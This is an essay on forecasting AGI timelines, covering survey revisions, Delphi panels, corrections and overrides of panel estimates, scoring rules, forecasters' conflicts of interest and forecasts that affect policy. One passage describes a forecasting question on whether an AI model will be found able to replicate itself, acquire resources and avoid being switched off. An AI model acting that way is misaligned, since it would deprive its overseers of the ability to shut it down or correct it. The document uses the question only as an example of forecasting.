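AI researchers' forecasts have changed greatly between surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AGI moved from 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, to 2047 in its 2023 survey. It is unclear whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit can't explain the 2061 date, which was 45 years away at the time, but it could explain 2047, which was 24 years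 away, and the latest survey's date of 2042, which was 18 years away.

Differences in who replied to each survey may also explain part of the change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that questioned earlier respondents again, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting. Their forecasts of human-level AI had hardly changed since 2016, although the 2019 respondents as a whole expected many narrower milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

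LEAP was designed to question the same people repeatedly. In summer 2025 its members forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. On it, credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them the same question again nine months later.

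| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, which closed about half the gap between them. These figures cover the 264 people who answered both times, so new members can't explain the change. But people who stay on a panel may differ from those who leave, and the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

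Of the experts who answered twice, 74% changed their forecast by at most one level, 15% raised it by more and 11% lowered it by more. Individual changes therefore probably had a standard deviation of roughly one level. With at least 200 experts, chance alone would then move the average by about 0.07 levels, so the rise of 0.20 levels is probably a real change of opinion.

It is harder to judge whether the experts revised their forecasts by the right amount. The institute published both sets of answers, but it considers this question too subjective to resolve, so it will never score either answer for accuracy. An expert who raised their forecast because of new evidence would earn the same as one who raised it because everyone around them had become more excited about AI.

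Some mistakes in updating are visible before a question resolves. A forecaster who expects to give AGI by 2040 a higher chance next year should give it that chance now. The average of the possible later forecasts, p′, must therefore equal the current forecast, p. It follows that

expected (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − expected p′(1 − p′)

The right-hand side is the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains when the question resolves, so the squared changes over the question's life should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For someone who starts at 40%, that total is 0.24. Each swing between 40% and 60% adds 0.04, so six swings reach the total. If most forecasters exceed their expected totals long before the question resolves, they are probably overreacting to news. An organiser would need many questions to be sure, because one eventful year could push the whole panel over its expected totals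 on every AI question at once.

### Discussion in groups

The Delphi method lets experts revise their answers in response to one another without meeting. A facilitator collects anonymous answers and reasons, sends everyone a summary, and asks them to answer again, usually for several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a famous professor is less able to sway the others by reputation and can more easily change their own answer. Researchers have used the method for AI in several fields, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The rounds take a long time, and experts drop out. Calleo and Pilla's 2025 "Real-Time AI Delphi" is designed to reduce both problems by using generative AI models to support the process.

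Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise can be misleading. Suppose four experts name 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2090 for AGI. The facilitator reports the median, 2050, and each expert moves halfway towards it. Their dates are now 2040, 2045, 2055 and 2070. The range has shrunk from 60 years to 30 and the median is still 2050, although the experts have learned only the group's median. An ordinary Delphi exercise doesn't score the experts, so they aren't penalised for moving towards the group. The facilitator can check whether this is happening by keeping the forecasts from every round and asking for a reason with each revision.

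The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, combining discussion with incentives. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, advertised questions about AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over periods from less than three years to more than 30.

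The tournament lasted four months and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Experts and superforecasters then discussed the questions in separate groups before joining mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions and gave prizes for good written rationales. Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that the design was meant to reward people for making others' forecasts more accurate as well as their own.

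Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The two groups' final median forecasts of AI timelines were still far apart.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| When will one AI system pass four tests much like those in Metaculus' stronger question? | 2060 (90% range 2035–2120) | 2046 (90% range 2029–2097) |
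| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm by 2050 that AGI exists? | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Will he do so by 2100? | 74.8% | 85% |

Only 23 or 24 experts answered the question about the date, and only 12 to 15 answered the one about Bostrom's verdict. But the gap between experts and superforecasters also appeared on other subjects. By the end, the experts gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

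The lack of convergence is surprising, since each group had four months to hear why the other disagreed. One possible explanation is that people risk little by ignoring a good argument about 2100, because they won't be proved wrong soon. Reciprocal scoring gives them a score sooner, but it rewards them for knowing what others believe, which they can do without being persuaded.

Another possibility was that participants hadn't listened to one another carefully. The institute tested this with a second project on AI risk, which brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. Ezra Karger described it in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *#200*). The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they largely understood one another's arguments but had hardly converged. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would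 have produced agreement. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than a typical panel.

The concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Their disagreement therefore did not come from different timelines to 2100.

The project also asked people to say in advance how they would revise their forecasts. One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that an AI model can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower the estimate to about 0.09% if there is no such finding, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09%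 is about 0.1%. Even the best short-term question was expected to narrow the 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

A timelines panel could use such answers to check whether forecasters update as they said they would. If an expert says that a certain benchmark result would move their median from 2045 to 2035, and the result arrives, the organiser can compare the expert's new median with 2035. The expert may have a good reason to give a different year, such as other news in the meantime, but would have to state it.

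Forecasters can also appear to revise their forecasts when only the question has changed. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, with no incentive for accuracy. The superforecasters' median was 13%, although those who had answered the Bostrom question had given a 21% chance that he would say AGI existed by 2050. The later survey used a stricter definition, under which cheap AI must be able to replace human labour entirely or transform the economy to a similar degree. It also came after the discussions had ended and overlapped with the release of ChatGPT. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed, so the fall from 21% to 13% shouldn't count as an update.

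### Corrections by the organiser

Organisers usually make small corrections before they analyse a survey. Murphy and colleagues list what they did to LEAP's answers:

- If an answer was outside the possible range, such as a share above 100%, they moved it to the nearest limit.
- If a forecaster's percentiles were out of order, they dropped that answer.
- If a forecast of the best future score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was below 19%, they raised it to 19%, which was already the record.
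- If a forecast of job growth exceeded 4,000 percentage points, they reduced it to that figure.

These steps changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts. Separately, Murphy and colleagues excluded people who averaged both less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per rationale. They did not exclude people for speed alone, because some panellists finish quickly after skipping questions on which they have inside information. The rule removed two experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%).

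The cap affects averages but hardly changes the medians that LEAP mostly publishes. If one of 300 experts typed 40,000 points by mistake, the average forecast of job growth would rise by about 133 points without the cap and about 13 with it.

The organiser must still decide whether to score the original answer or the corrected one. Suppose an expert gives 10% as the 25th percentile for FrontierMath, the institute raises it to 19%, and the true result is 60%. The quantile penalty is 12.5 for the original and 10.25 for the correction. Murphy and colleagues don't specify which version counts towards prizes. Scoring the original is the better choice because it penalises experts for their own carelessness, and the organiser can still use the corrected answer in the published estimate.

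The corrections are also judgements about the world, though most are safe. A record on a benchmark can't normally fall, but the benchmark's owner could withdraw a result or replace faulty problems. If an expert answered 15% because they expected this, the correction overruled their forecast. Organisers can avoid this by showing experts the correction and asking them to confirm it. They can also avoid suspicion by setting the rules for exclusions before looking at the answers.

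### Judgement added to models, and words added to numbers

The AI Futures Project relies much more on judgement, since its members can depart from their models' outputs. It publishes each update with the author's name and a date, so readers can find the earlier forecasts.

Anyone could score these updates later. For example, Lifland moved the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The quantile score at the median is half the error in years, so the revision will have improved the score by 1.5 points if the milestone arrives in 2027 or earlier, and worsened it by the same amount if it arrives in 2030 or later. The new median scores better for any arrival up to the end of 2028. But the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a scorer would first have to decide whether one had occurred.

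Scoring the revision as a whole would not separate the model from the author's judgement. Suppose a model's median is 2032, its author publishes 2029 instead, and the milestone arrives in 2030. The author's judgement reduced the error from two years to one. Readers can tell this only if the author published both dates at the time, along with the version of the model that produced the 2032 date.

Whoever writes the summary often makes the last change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LEAP's spring survey, the heading above the AGI results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The condition that the panel agrees before 2100 appears only in the text below. Leaving it out of the heading makes AGI seem seven or eight years closer. Corrections to individual answers probably changed any median by much less.

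A mistake in a summary is also hard to retract. After titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that LEAP's 23% for "rapid progress" was a share of votes, the institute corrected the paper's three references to it and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. But an automatically generated summary in the announcement's comments still presents the 23% as a probability, as does a copy of the paper on another website. Critics' quotations also preserve the old wording, so readers can use them to see what changed. A dated list of corrections in the paper would serve readers better.

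Some disputes are about how a summary describes a forecast, even when the number is right. Good Judgment, for example, objected to the word "bullish" in LEAP's summary of superforecasters' views. Superforecasters did give the earliest median date for AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. But Good Judgment pointed out that many of them expected an early win because of how the benchmark works. It compares AI systems with a human result from 2024, includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, and tests several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. The summary did mention that people debate the milestone's significance, which makes the complaint less serious. Still, a reader who saw only "bullish" would probably conclude that superforecasters expect AI to match their judgement by 2028, a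 reading many of them had argued against.

### Whether adjustments improve forecasts

The best evidence on adjustments comes from companies that forecast their sales. Software produces a first forecast, a planner may change it, and actual sales are known within weeks or months. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies.

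The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism.

The difference between large and small changes makes sense. Planners probably make a large change when they know something specific that the software doesn't, such as a coming sales promotion. A small change may only be a reaction to noise or an attempt to look useful. It also can't improve accuracy much, because an adjustment can't reduce an error by more than its own size. An analyst who moves an AGI median by six months, for example, can reduce its error by at most six months.

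The comparison with AI timelines has limits. Sales planners handle many products and soon see their mistakes, while an analyst of AGI may never learn whether a revision was right. The software in the study also relied on past sales of the same product, and AGI has no such history. A timeline model depends heavily on its authors' assumptions, so their judgement may deserve more weight than a planner's, or it may only repeat what they already built into the model.

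It is also unclear which direction would count as optimism. A salesperson hopes for high sales, but an AI researcher might hope for an early date, a late one, or one they have already defended. The study gives an organiser good reason to ask for evidence with every change and to discourage small changes, but not to distrust earlier dates in particular.

### Paying for the difference

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to score revisions. Under his market scoring rule, anyone may change the current estimate, and the organiser later pays them the new estimate's score minus the old one's. If the new estimate scores lower, they pay the organiser the difference.

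With the log score, someone who moves a probability from s to r receives ln(r/s) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)) if it doesn't. Suppose a panel gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and an analyst raises it to 35%. The analyst earns ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.56 if AGI arrives in time and loses 0.21 if it doesn't, because ln(0.65/0.80) = −0.21. The change pays on average only if the analyst believes the chance is above

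0.21/(0.56 + 0.21) ≈ 27%

The analyst can't affect the old score, so the rule is proper for a single revision, meaning that the best revision is always to the analyst's true belief.

| Analyst's belief | Expected payment for moving 20% to 35% | Expected payment for moving 20% to the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.054 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.016 | +0.007 |
| 30% | +0.023 | +0.028 |
| 35% | +0.061 | +0.061 |
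| 50% | +0.176 | +0.223 |

A revision in the right direction can still worsen a forecast's expected Brier score if it is too large. If the old estimate is 20% and an analyst believes the probability is 25%, a small increase would improve the score the analyst expects, but raising the estimate to 35% would worsen it. Raising it to 35% improves the expected score only if the analyst believes the probability is above 27.5%, the midpoint between the old and new estimates.

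The rule also works for a series of changes. Suppose a director lowers the analyst's 35% to 30%. If AGI arrives by 2035, the analyst earns 0.56 and the director loses 0.15. If it doesn't, the analyst loses 0.21 and the director earns 0.07. The two payments add up to the score of the last estimate (30%) minus the score of the first (20%), because the scores in between cancel. This limits the organiser's total cost, however many people change the estimate. Starting from 20%, the cost can't exceed 1.61 points if AGI arrives by 2035 or 0.22 if it doesn't, which is $161 or $22 at $100 a point.

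An organiser would have to adapt the rule before using it on staff, because few analysts will agree to pay their employer when they are wrong. The organiser could add the result, positive or negative, to a fixed bonus large enough to cover any loss. For a question about 2035, the payment would also come late, and the value of money after AGI would distort the incentive, as it does for any other payment.

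People who can revise more than once may gain by misleading others first. Suppose a forecaster believes 35%, finds the estimate at 20% and lowers it to 10%. Given that belief, the forecaster expects to lose 0.166 on this move. If another person takes the change as bad news and lowers the estimate further, to 5%, the first forecaster can then raise it to 35% and expects to gain 0.434. The two moves together gain 0.268, compared with 0.061 for going straight to 35%. If nobody follows, lowering the estimate to 10% and then raising it to 35% still gains 0.061 in total, so the forecaster loses nothing on average by bluffing. The organiser can prevent this by allowing each person only one revision, which is all that an analyst who signs off the final number would usually have.

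The rule may also be too weak to stop an analyst who wants a particular headline. Someone who believes the probability is 20% but publishes 35% loses only 0.054 points on average, or $5.42 at $100 a point.

### Keeping and scoring both versions

An organiser who doesn't want to pay for overrides can still keep a record of them. Each entry needs the panel's estimate, the published estimate, the name of the person who made the override, the reason, and the date. The organiser stores the panel's individual answers unchanged and scores forecasters on those. When the question resolves, the organiser scores both estimates with the same rule and publishes the difference in scores.

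The panel's estimate and the analyst's revision should date from the same moment. Suppose a panel answers in April, METR publishes a striking result in May, and an analyst raises the panel's estimate in June. The analyst may then score better only because they saw the May result, which the panel would have used too. The organiser can ask the panel, or at least a few of its members, again in June and compare the analyst's estimate with the new answers. If scores are averaged over time, both estimates must also be scored over the same days, with weights that the organiser fixed in advance.

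The organiser can score both the original forecast and the revised one but publish only one of them, so it doesn't have to publish a number it considers wrong in order to test it. The exception is a forecast whose publication could affect the outcome, for example by prompting a government to slow AI development.

Telling a good analyst from a lucky one takes many overrides. If the panel always gives 20% and the analyst always changes it to the correct probability of 35%, the analyst's average gain is 0.061 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The total gain reaches twice its standard deviation after about 145 independent questions. The events in AI questions tend to happen together, so the real number would be higher. An organiser can build a record faster by having the same analyst adjust short-term forecasts about benchmarks, prices and sales, although skill at those may not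 carry over to AGI.

The record should include estimates the analyst reviewed but left unchanged, each counted as a difference of zero, to show how much the reviews improve the published forecasts as a whole. Analysts who intervene only when sure may have a good average on the estimates they change but add little to the panel's overall accuracy. Changing every estimate by a few points may make the forecasts slightly worse on most questions.

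A heading can go through the same process if someone first restates it as a forecast. For example, "AGI by 2050" becomes the claim that there is at least a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2050. An editor can then check that claim against the panel's answers before publication.

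## When forecasters care about the published number

Both the analyst who signs off a panel's estimate and the forecasters on the panel may want a particular headline. A forecaster has an outside stake if they gain or lose anything from the published estimate apart from their score. Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters have no outside stake.

### Who has a stake in AI timelines

Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to Murphy and colleagues. A published forecast of early AGI could help these companies raise money, but it could also bring regulation sooner. A panellist with shares in a leading AI company might want a high forecast of such companies' value published, whatever they believe. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how much leading AI companies would be worth per employee, and the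 median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million.

Policy experts may have a cause to promote. The panel's 119 policy experts include staff of the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies. A group that works on AI risk may also find it easier to raise money when published dates are early. Open Philanthropy, one of LEAP's two named funders, also pays for work on AI risk, though that doesn't show that anyone has changed a forecast to please it.

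If some forecasters want a higher published number and others want a lower one, their biases partly cancel out in a combined estimate. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts also give similar forecasts, which is weak evidence that forecasters' employers don't strongly affect their forecasts. The evidence is weak because 20 people from five companies are too few to reveal a modest bias, and colleagues at the same company can want different headlines.

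Panellists who skip questions because they have inside information avoid one conflict of interest, but the published estimate then lacks their knowledge. Suppose 319 people answer a question, and the middle half of their answers is spread evenly between 30% and 70%. If another 20 people with inside information would all have answered above 70% but skip the question, the published median is about 2.5 percentage points lower than if they had answered.

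### How far a stake moves a report

Let p be the forecaster's belief and r their report. Under a Brier payment with b dollars at stake, misreporting costs b(r − p)² on average. Let a be the weight of the report in the published probability, and let λ be what the forecaster gains if that probability rises from 0 to 100%. The forecaster wants to maximise

λar − b(r − p)²

Raising r slightly gains λa and costs 2b(r − p). These are equal at the best report,

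r = p + λa/(2b)

The formula holds as long as the result is between 0 and 100%. A forecaster who wants a low number has a negative λ and shifts their forecast downwards.

As an illustration with invented stakes, suppose an organiser averages 339 forecasts, so a is 1/339, and b is $100. If a forecaster gains $50 for each percentage point added to the published estimate, λ is $5,000, and the forecaster's best report is about 7 percentage points above their belief. Someone with $1 million of shares in an AI company would have a stake of this size if each extra point raised the share price by 0.005%.

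The forecaster gains only 54 cents by misreporting, so conscience or habit could easily prevent it. But the number is published within months, while the score may come decades later. If the forecaster discounts money at 5% a year, the same stake in the published number affects forecasts on distant questions much more.

| When the organiser pays the $100 | Value in 2026 | Best report |
|---|---|---|
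| At once | $100 | 7 points above the belief |
| 2050 | $31 | 24 points above the belief |
| 2100 | Less than $3 | 100%, whatever the belief |
| Never | $0 | 100%, whatever the belief |

In the last row, only honesty and reputation restrain the forecaster. Unpaid surveys and the oldest AGI questions on public platforms come close to this case.

The effect on the published average depends on how many forecasters share the motive. If the organiser pays at once, the average rises by 7 points when all 339 forecasters have this stake and by 0.4 points when only the 20 employees of the five companies have it. Weighting can strengthen the motive, because an expert who counts double in the average has twice as much reason to misreport.

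A log score keeps reports of small probabilities closer to what the forecaster believes. On the scale used earlier to compare the two rules, a forecaster with the stake above who believes the probability is 2% would report 9% under the Brier score but only about 3% under the log score. At a belief of 50%, the log score does slightly worse, because the forecaster would report 60% under it and 57% under the Brier score.

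### Medians and Moulin's theorem

LEAP and Metaculus mostly publish medians, and a single forecast affects a median differently from an average. If five forecasters report 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, the average is 36% and the median is 30%. A forecaster who believes 50% and wants readers to see 50% could raise the average to 46% by reporting 100%, but the median would stay at 30%. That forecaster could change the median only by reporting less than 30%, which would move it further from 50%.

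*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) restates a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin that generalises this example. The theorem assumes that each forecaster has single-peaked preferences, meaning that they have one favourite published value and never prefer a value further from it to a nearer one on the same side. A rule is strategyproof if no forecaster can get a published value they like better by reporting something other than their favourite.

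Moulin showed that a rule that treats n forecasters equally is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, known as phantom voters. With five forecasters, three phantoms at 0% and three at 100% cancel out and leave the ordinary median. If the organiser instead spaces the six phantoms evenly from 0% to 100%, the published value in the example is 40%, and forecasters still gain nothing by misreporting.

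The theorem shows that when the median is published, forecasters do best by reporting the number they want published, which may not be the number they believe. A campaigner who believes 20% but wants readers to see 80% does best by reporting 80%. Someone who always prefers a higher number does best by reporting 100%. Reporting honestly is the best strategy only for forecasters who want the published estimate to match their own view.

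Everyone else can be more tempted to misreport under a median than under an average. Suppose the middle half of 339 reports is again spread evenly from 30% to 70%, so neighbouring reports are about 0.24 points apart. A forecaster believes 45%, knows that the median will be 50%, and gains $50 for each point the published number rises. Reporting 51% instead of 45% loses them 36 cents in expected score pay but raises the median by about 0.24 points, which earns them about $12. The same false report would raise an average by less than 0.02 points and earn them 88 cents.

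Forecasters usually can't work out the median so precisely, but on Metaculus they can see the current Community Prediction for most of the time a question is open. It gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a forecaster with a stake in the result can also keep their influence high by regularly re-entering the same number.

The median's main advantage is still its resistance to extreme answers. It stays within the range of the honest answers as long as more than half of the forecasters are honest.

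That majority is easier to guarantee on an invited panel than on an open website. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster could open many puppet accounts and enter bad forecasts through them to make her own record look better by comparison. The same accounts could push a public median up or down.

Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's result from single numbers to whole distributions. Their work is meant for events too distant to pay forecasters for, or decisions whose consequences could be catastrophic, and AGI arguably fits both. They require that, for every threshold, no expert can misreport to bring the published probability of staying below it closer to their own. For timelines, the thresholds are dates, and taking the median of the experts' probabilities for each date meets this condition. It therefore holds for whichever year a government later uses.

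This method can hide disagreement. If one expert is certain of 2030, another of 2040 and a third of 2060, the published forecast gives 2040 a 100% chance. Laraki and Varloot's "proportional-cumulative" method also meets the condition, but it would give each of the three years a one-third chance.

### Expecting to be discounted

Overrides can bring back the exaggeration that a median prevents. Say an editor thinks AI experts are too excited and always publishes a number halfway between the panel's median and 20%. A panel whose members all want readers to see 40% has to report 60%. If the editor notices the inflation and moves three-quarters of the way to 20% instead, the panel has to report 100%. The editor then can't distinguish people who believe 40% from people who believe 70%, because both report 100%.

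The editor's discount makes a forecaster who wants the highest possible number exaggerate less. It halves the effect of each report, which halves a in the formula, so the forecaster's best report falls from 7 points above their belief to less than 4. But forecasters who want the public to see their honest view exaggerate more in response to the discount. Publishing the panel's own estimate beside the editor's would give them less reason to exaggerate.

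### Reputation

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) question the usual expectation that professional forecasters will reveal everything they know because accuracy brings rewards. A forecaster who wants to look well informed may do better by shifting the forecast away from what they believe, in a direction that depends on how the audience decides whom to respect.

An earlier version of *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) presents a reputational model in which an audience compares each forecast with what happened to judge how good the forecaster's private information was. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, forecasters move them towards the common starting point.

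The earlier example shows why. The field starts from 2050 and the expert's equally strong private evidence points to 2034, so the honest forecast is 2042. An audience that assumes the expert is honest would infer from a forecast of 2042 that the evidence pointed to 2034. But the expert's best guess of the arrival date is 2042, so the expert would probably look better in hindsight if the audience believed the evidence had pointed to 2042. The expert can give that impression by forecasting 2046, halfway between 2050 and 2042.

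An audience that understood this would correct for it, which would give the expert a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the audience has correct expectations, forecasts become imprecise instead of shaded. The expert might say only that AGI will come "earlier than most people think". The audience can believe such a statement because it leaves the expert less room for small adjustments, but an organiser who needs a year can do little with it.

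Winner-take-all contests instead push forecasts too far apart. Fame can have the same effect, because people would remember the only forecaster who named the right year for AGI, while most would forget the many who named a wrong one.

An AI expert may therefore herd or exaggerate, depending on the audience. A professor who wants colleagues to see them as sensible has reason to stay near the accepted date, while a writer who needs public attention has reason to move away from it. The accepted date may also be 2030 in one circle and 2060 in another. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the audience eventually learns the outcome. But with AGI, the audience may have to judge forecasters for decades by whether their dates sound reasonable, which probably gives forecasters more reason to stay near the accepted date.

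*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in one model and reviews the evidence, drawing on a large literature about analysts. Outcomes tend to lie further from the consensus than individual forecasts do if forecasters herd, and nearer to it if they exaggerate. An organiser could look for these patterns in short-term AI questions, although the same expert might herd on AGI and exaggerate on benchmarks.

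Anonymity removes much of the reputational motive, because readers who see only the panel's median can't admire or mock a particular expert's date. But it doesn't change λ, since a campaigner or shareholder gains from the published number whether or not their name appears beside it. Anonymity also removes the embarrassment that might keep a campaigner from answering 100%.

As a compromise, the organiser can keep forecasters' names for scoring but hide them from the public. The organiser can then publish results by type of employer, so readers can see whether people with similar interests give similar answers. This gives small groups little protection, because a reader who sees the answers of three economists from one institute can guess who said what.

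### Paying to cancel a stake

An organiser who knows exactly what an expert stands to gain can cancel that gain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a decision maker who acts on the forecast of an expert who cares about the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

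For example, a government might require licences for large AI models if an expert gives at least a 25% chance of AGI by 2032. The expert is paid up to $100 under the Brier score, and having the licensing rule is worth $4 to them. An expert who believes the chance is 5% loses $4 on average by reporting 25%, so anyone whose true estimate is between 5% and 25% does best by reporting 25%. Such a small benefit can distort the forecast this much because a small change in the report can switch the decision.

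Boutilier solves this by subtracting the expert's benefit from the payment. The organiser pays the usual Brier amount, less $4 if the government introduces licences. The expert's total, including the $4 benefit, then equals the Brier amount whatever the government does, so an honest forecast again maximises the expert's expected total. An expert who would lose $4 from licences receives $4 extra if the government introduces them. Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting has the same form, a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision.

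The expert must also be willing to take part. In this example, an honest forecast brings an expected total of between $75 and $100. An expert who believes the probability is 50% and values licences at $90 would expect $75 from taking part, but would get $90 by staying away if the government introduced licences anyway. To prevent this, the organiser has to offer at least as much as the expert would get from their favourite decision. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decision maker's, or employees whose manager can require them to forecast.

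The organiser only has to promise to subtract whatever the expert gains from the resulting decision, and doesn't have to announce the 25% threshold in advance. Keeping the threshold secret while using an ordinary score reduces the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it.

The expert's stake is much harder to know. If the organiser subtracts $4 but the true benefit is anywhere from $3 to $5, the expert can still gain up to $1 by changing the decision, which is enough to make it worthwhile to report a forecast up to 10 points from their true belief. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind. The damage is also limited because an expert lies only to cross a threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent between the two decisions. The organiser can reduce the damage further by using a scoring rule whose curve bends most sharply near the threshold.

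These limits help little when the stakes are large and vague. An AI company's employee might lose $100,000 in share value if licensing were introduced, and the organiser would have to pay the employee $100,000 for helping to bring it about. Nobody knows how much a campaigner values an early date, and a campaigner would have a reason to misstate that value if asked. Boutilier also finds that the cost generally grows in proportion to the number of experts. For a panel of 339, it would be cheaper to recruit people without a strong interest in the result. Superforecasters may come closest, and in LEAP's spring survey their median year for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts'.

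### Forecasts that change what happens

A published timeline could lead a government to slow AI development or investors to speed it up. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasts of an Ebola outbreak can affect how people respond, so the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate. A forecaster who cares about the deaths then cares about the published number for reasons other than their score.

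Sometimes no published number can be accurate. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2032 if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if the government slows it down, which the government will do if the published chance is at least 50%. Any published number below 50% is then wrong because the true chance is 60%, and any number of 50% or more is wrong because the true chance is 10%.

If the true chance responds gradually to the published forecast, an accurate forecast can exist. Suppose the chance starts at 60% and falls by 5 points for every 10 points in the published forecast. A forecast of 40% is then accurate, because it lowers the chance to 40%. But a forecaster who controls the published number gets a slightly better expected Brier score by saying 42.5%. This lowers the true chance to about 39%, and an event is easier to predict the further its chance is from 50%. The Brier score is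 no longer proper here, because the proof that it is proper assumes the forecaster can't change the true chance.

The organiser can avoid the impossible number by asking for a separate forecast under each policy. The forecaster in the first example can then report 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. But only one policy will take effect, so the organiser can score only one of the two forecasts.

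An expert can earn more by giving a false forecast when the forecasts decide which policy is adopted. For example, a government wants to delay AGI beyond 2032 and will choose either licences or a voluntary agreement, whichever has the lower forecast chance of AGI by then. An expert believes the chance is 30% with licences and 95% with the agreement. If the expert reports both honestly, the government chooses licences and the expert expects a Brier payment of $79. If the expert instead reports 100% for licences, the government chooses the agreement, and the expert's honest 95% forecast earns $95.25 on average. The false forecast is never scored because licences are not adopted. The expert gains because the outcome is easier to predict under the agreement, so even an expert who doesn't care about the policy has a reason to lie.

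According to Boutilier, Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of decisions based on such forecasts, and Chen and Kash extended it to more kinds of information and decision policies. One remedy is to leave the choice partly to chance. The government chooses the policy with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The organiser scores the forecast for the policy that happens and divides the payment by the chance that policy had. If S₁ and S₂ are the payments for the two forecasts, the forecaster expects

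0.9 × S₁/0.9 + 0.1 × S₂/0.1 = S₁ + S₂

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. She can now expect $174.25 if she reports honestly, compared with $125.25 if she makes the false claim about licences.

Boutilier notes that choosing the policy at random can also help when the expert does care about the decision. If the probability of each policy changes smoothly with the forecast, a small lie shifts those probabilities only slightly rather than switching the whole decision, and a strong enough score can outweigh what the expert gains by lying.

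The method is hard to use for AI policy. A government would have to commit to a one-in-ten chance of adopting the policy it believes is worse, and then adopt that policy if it was drawn. Reducing that chance to 1% would make the commitment easier but raise the maximum payment from $1,000 to $10,000. Companies and other governments can also make or undo a decision to slow AI down. Officials could randomise smaller decisions, such as which companies they inspect first, but forecasts about inspections would reveal little about when AGI will arrive.

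### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasters set aside the effects of policy by making their forecasts conditional. The AI Futures Project's latest dates, for instance, apply only if no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place. Such a forecast remains valid even if a government acts because of it. But a substantial slowdown would make the forecast impossible to score, and unless "substantial" is defined, a forecaster whose date has passed can claim that a substantial slowdown occurred.

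Readers can't directly compare a date that assumes no slowdown with an unconditional one. If the chance of AGI by 2032 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The Forecasting Research Institute states no condition about a slowdown for LEAP's AGI question, so the experts' answers should account for how likely they think a slowdown is.

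This probably explains only part of the gap between the two sources. LEAP's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Its typical expert could agree that the chance is 50% without intervention only if they also saw a 60% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI until after 2039.

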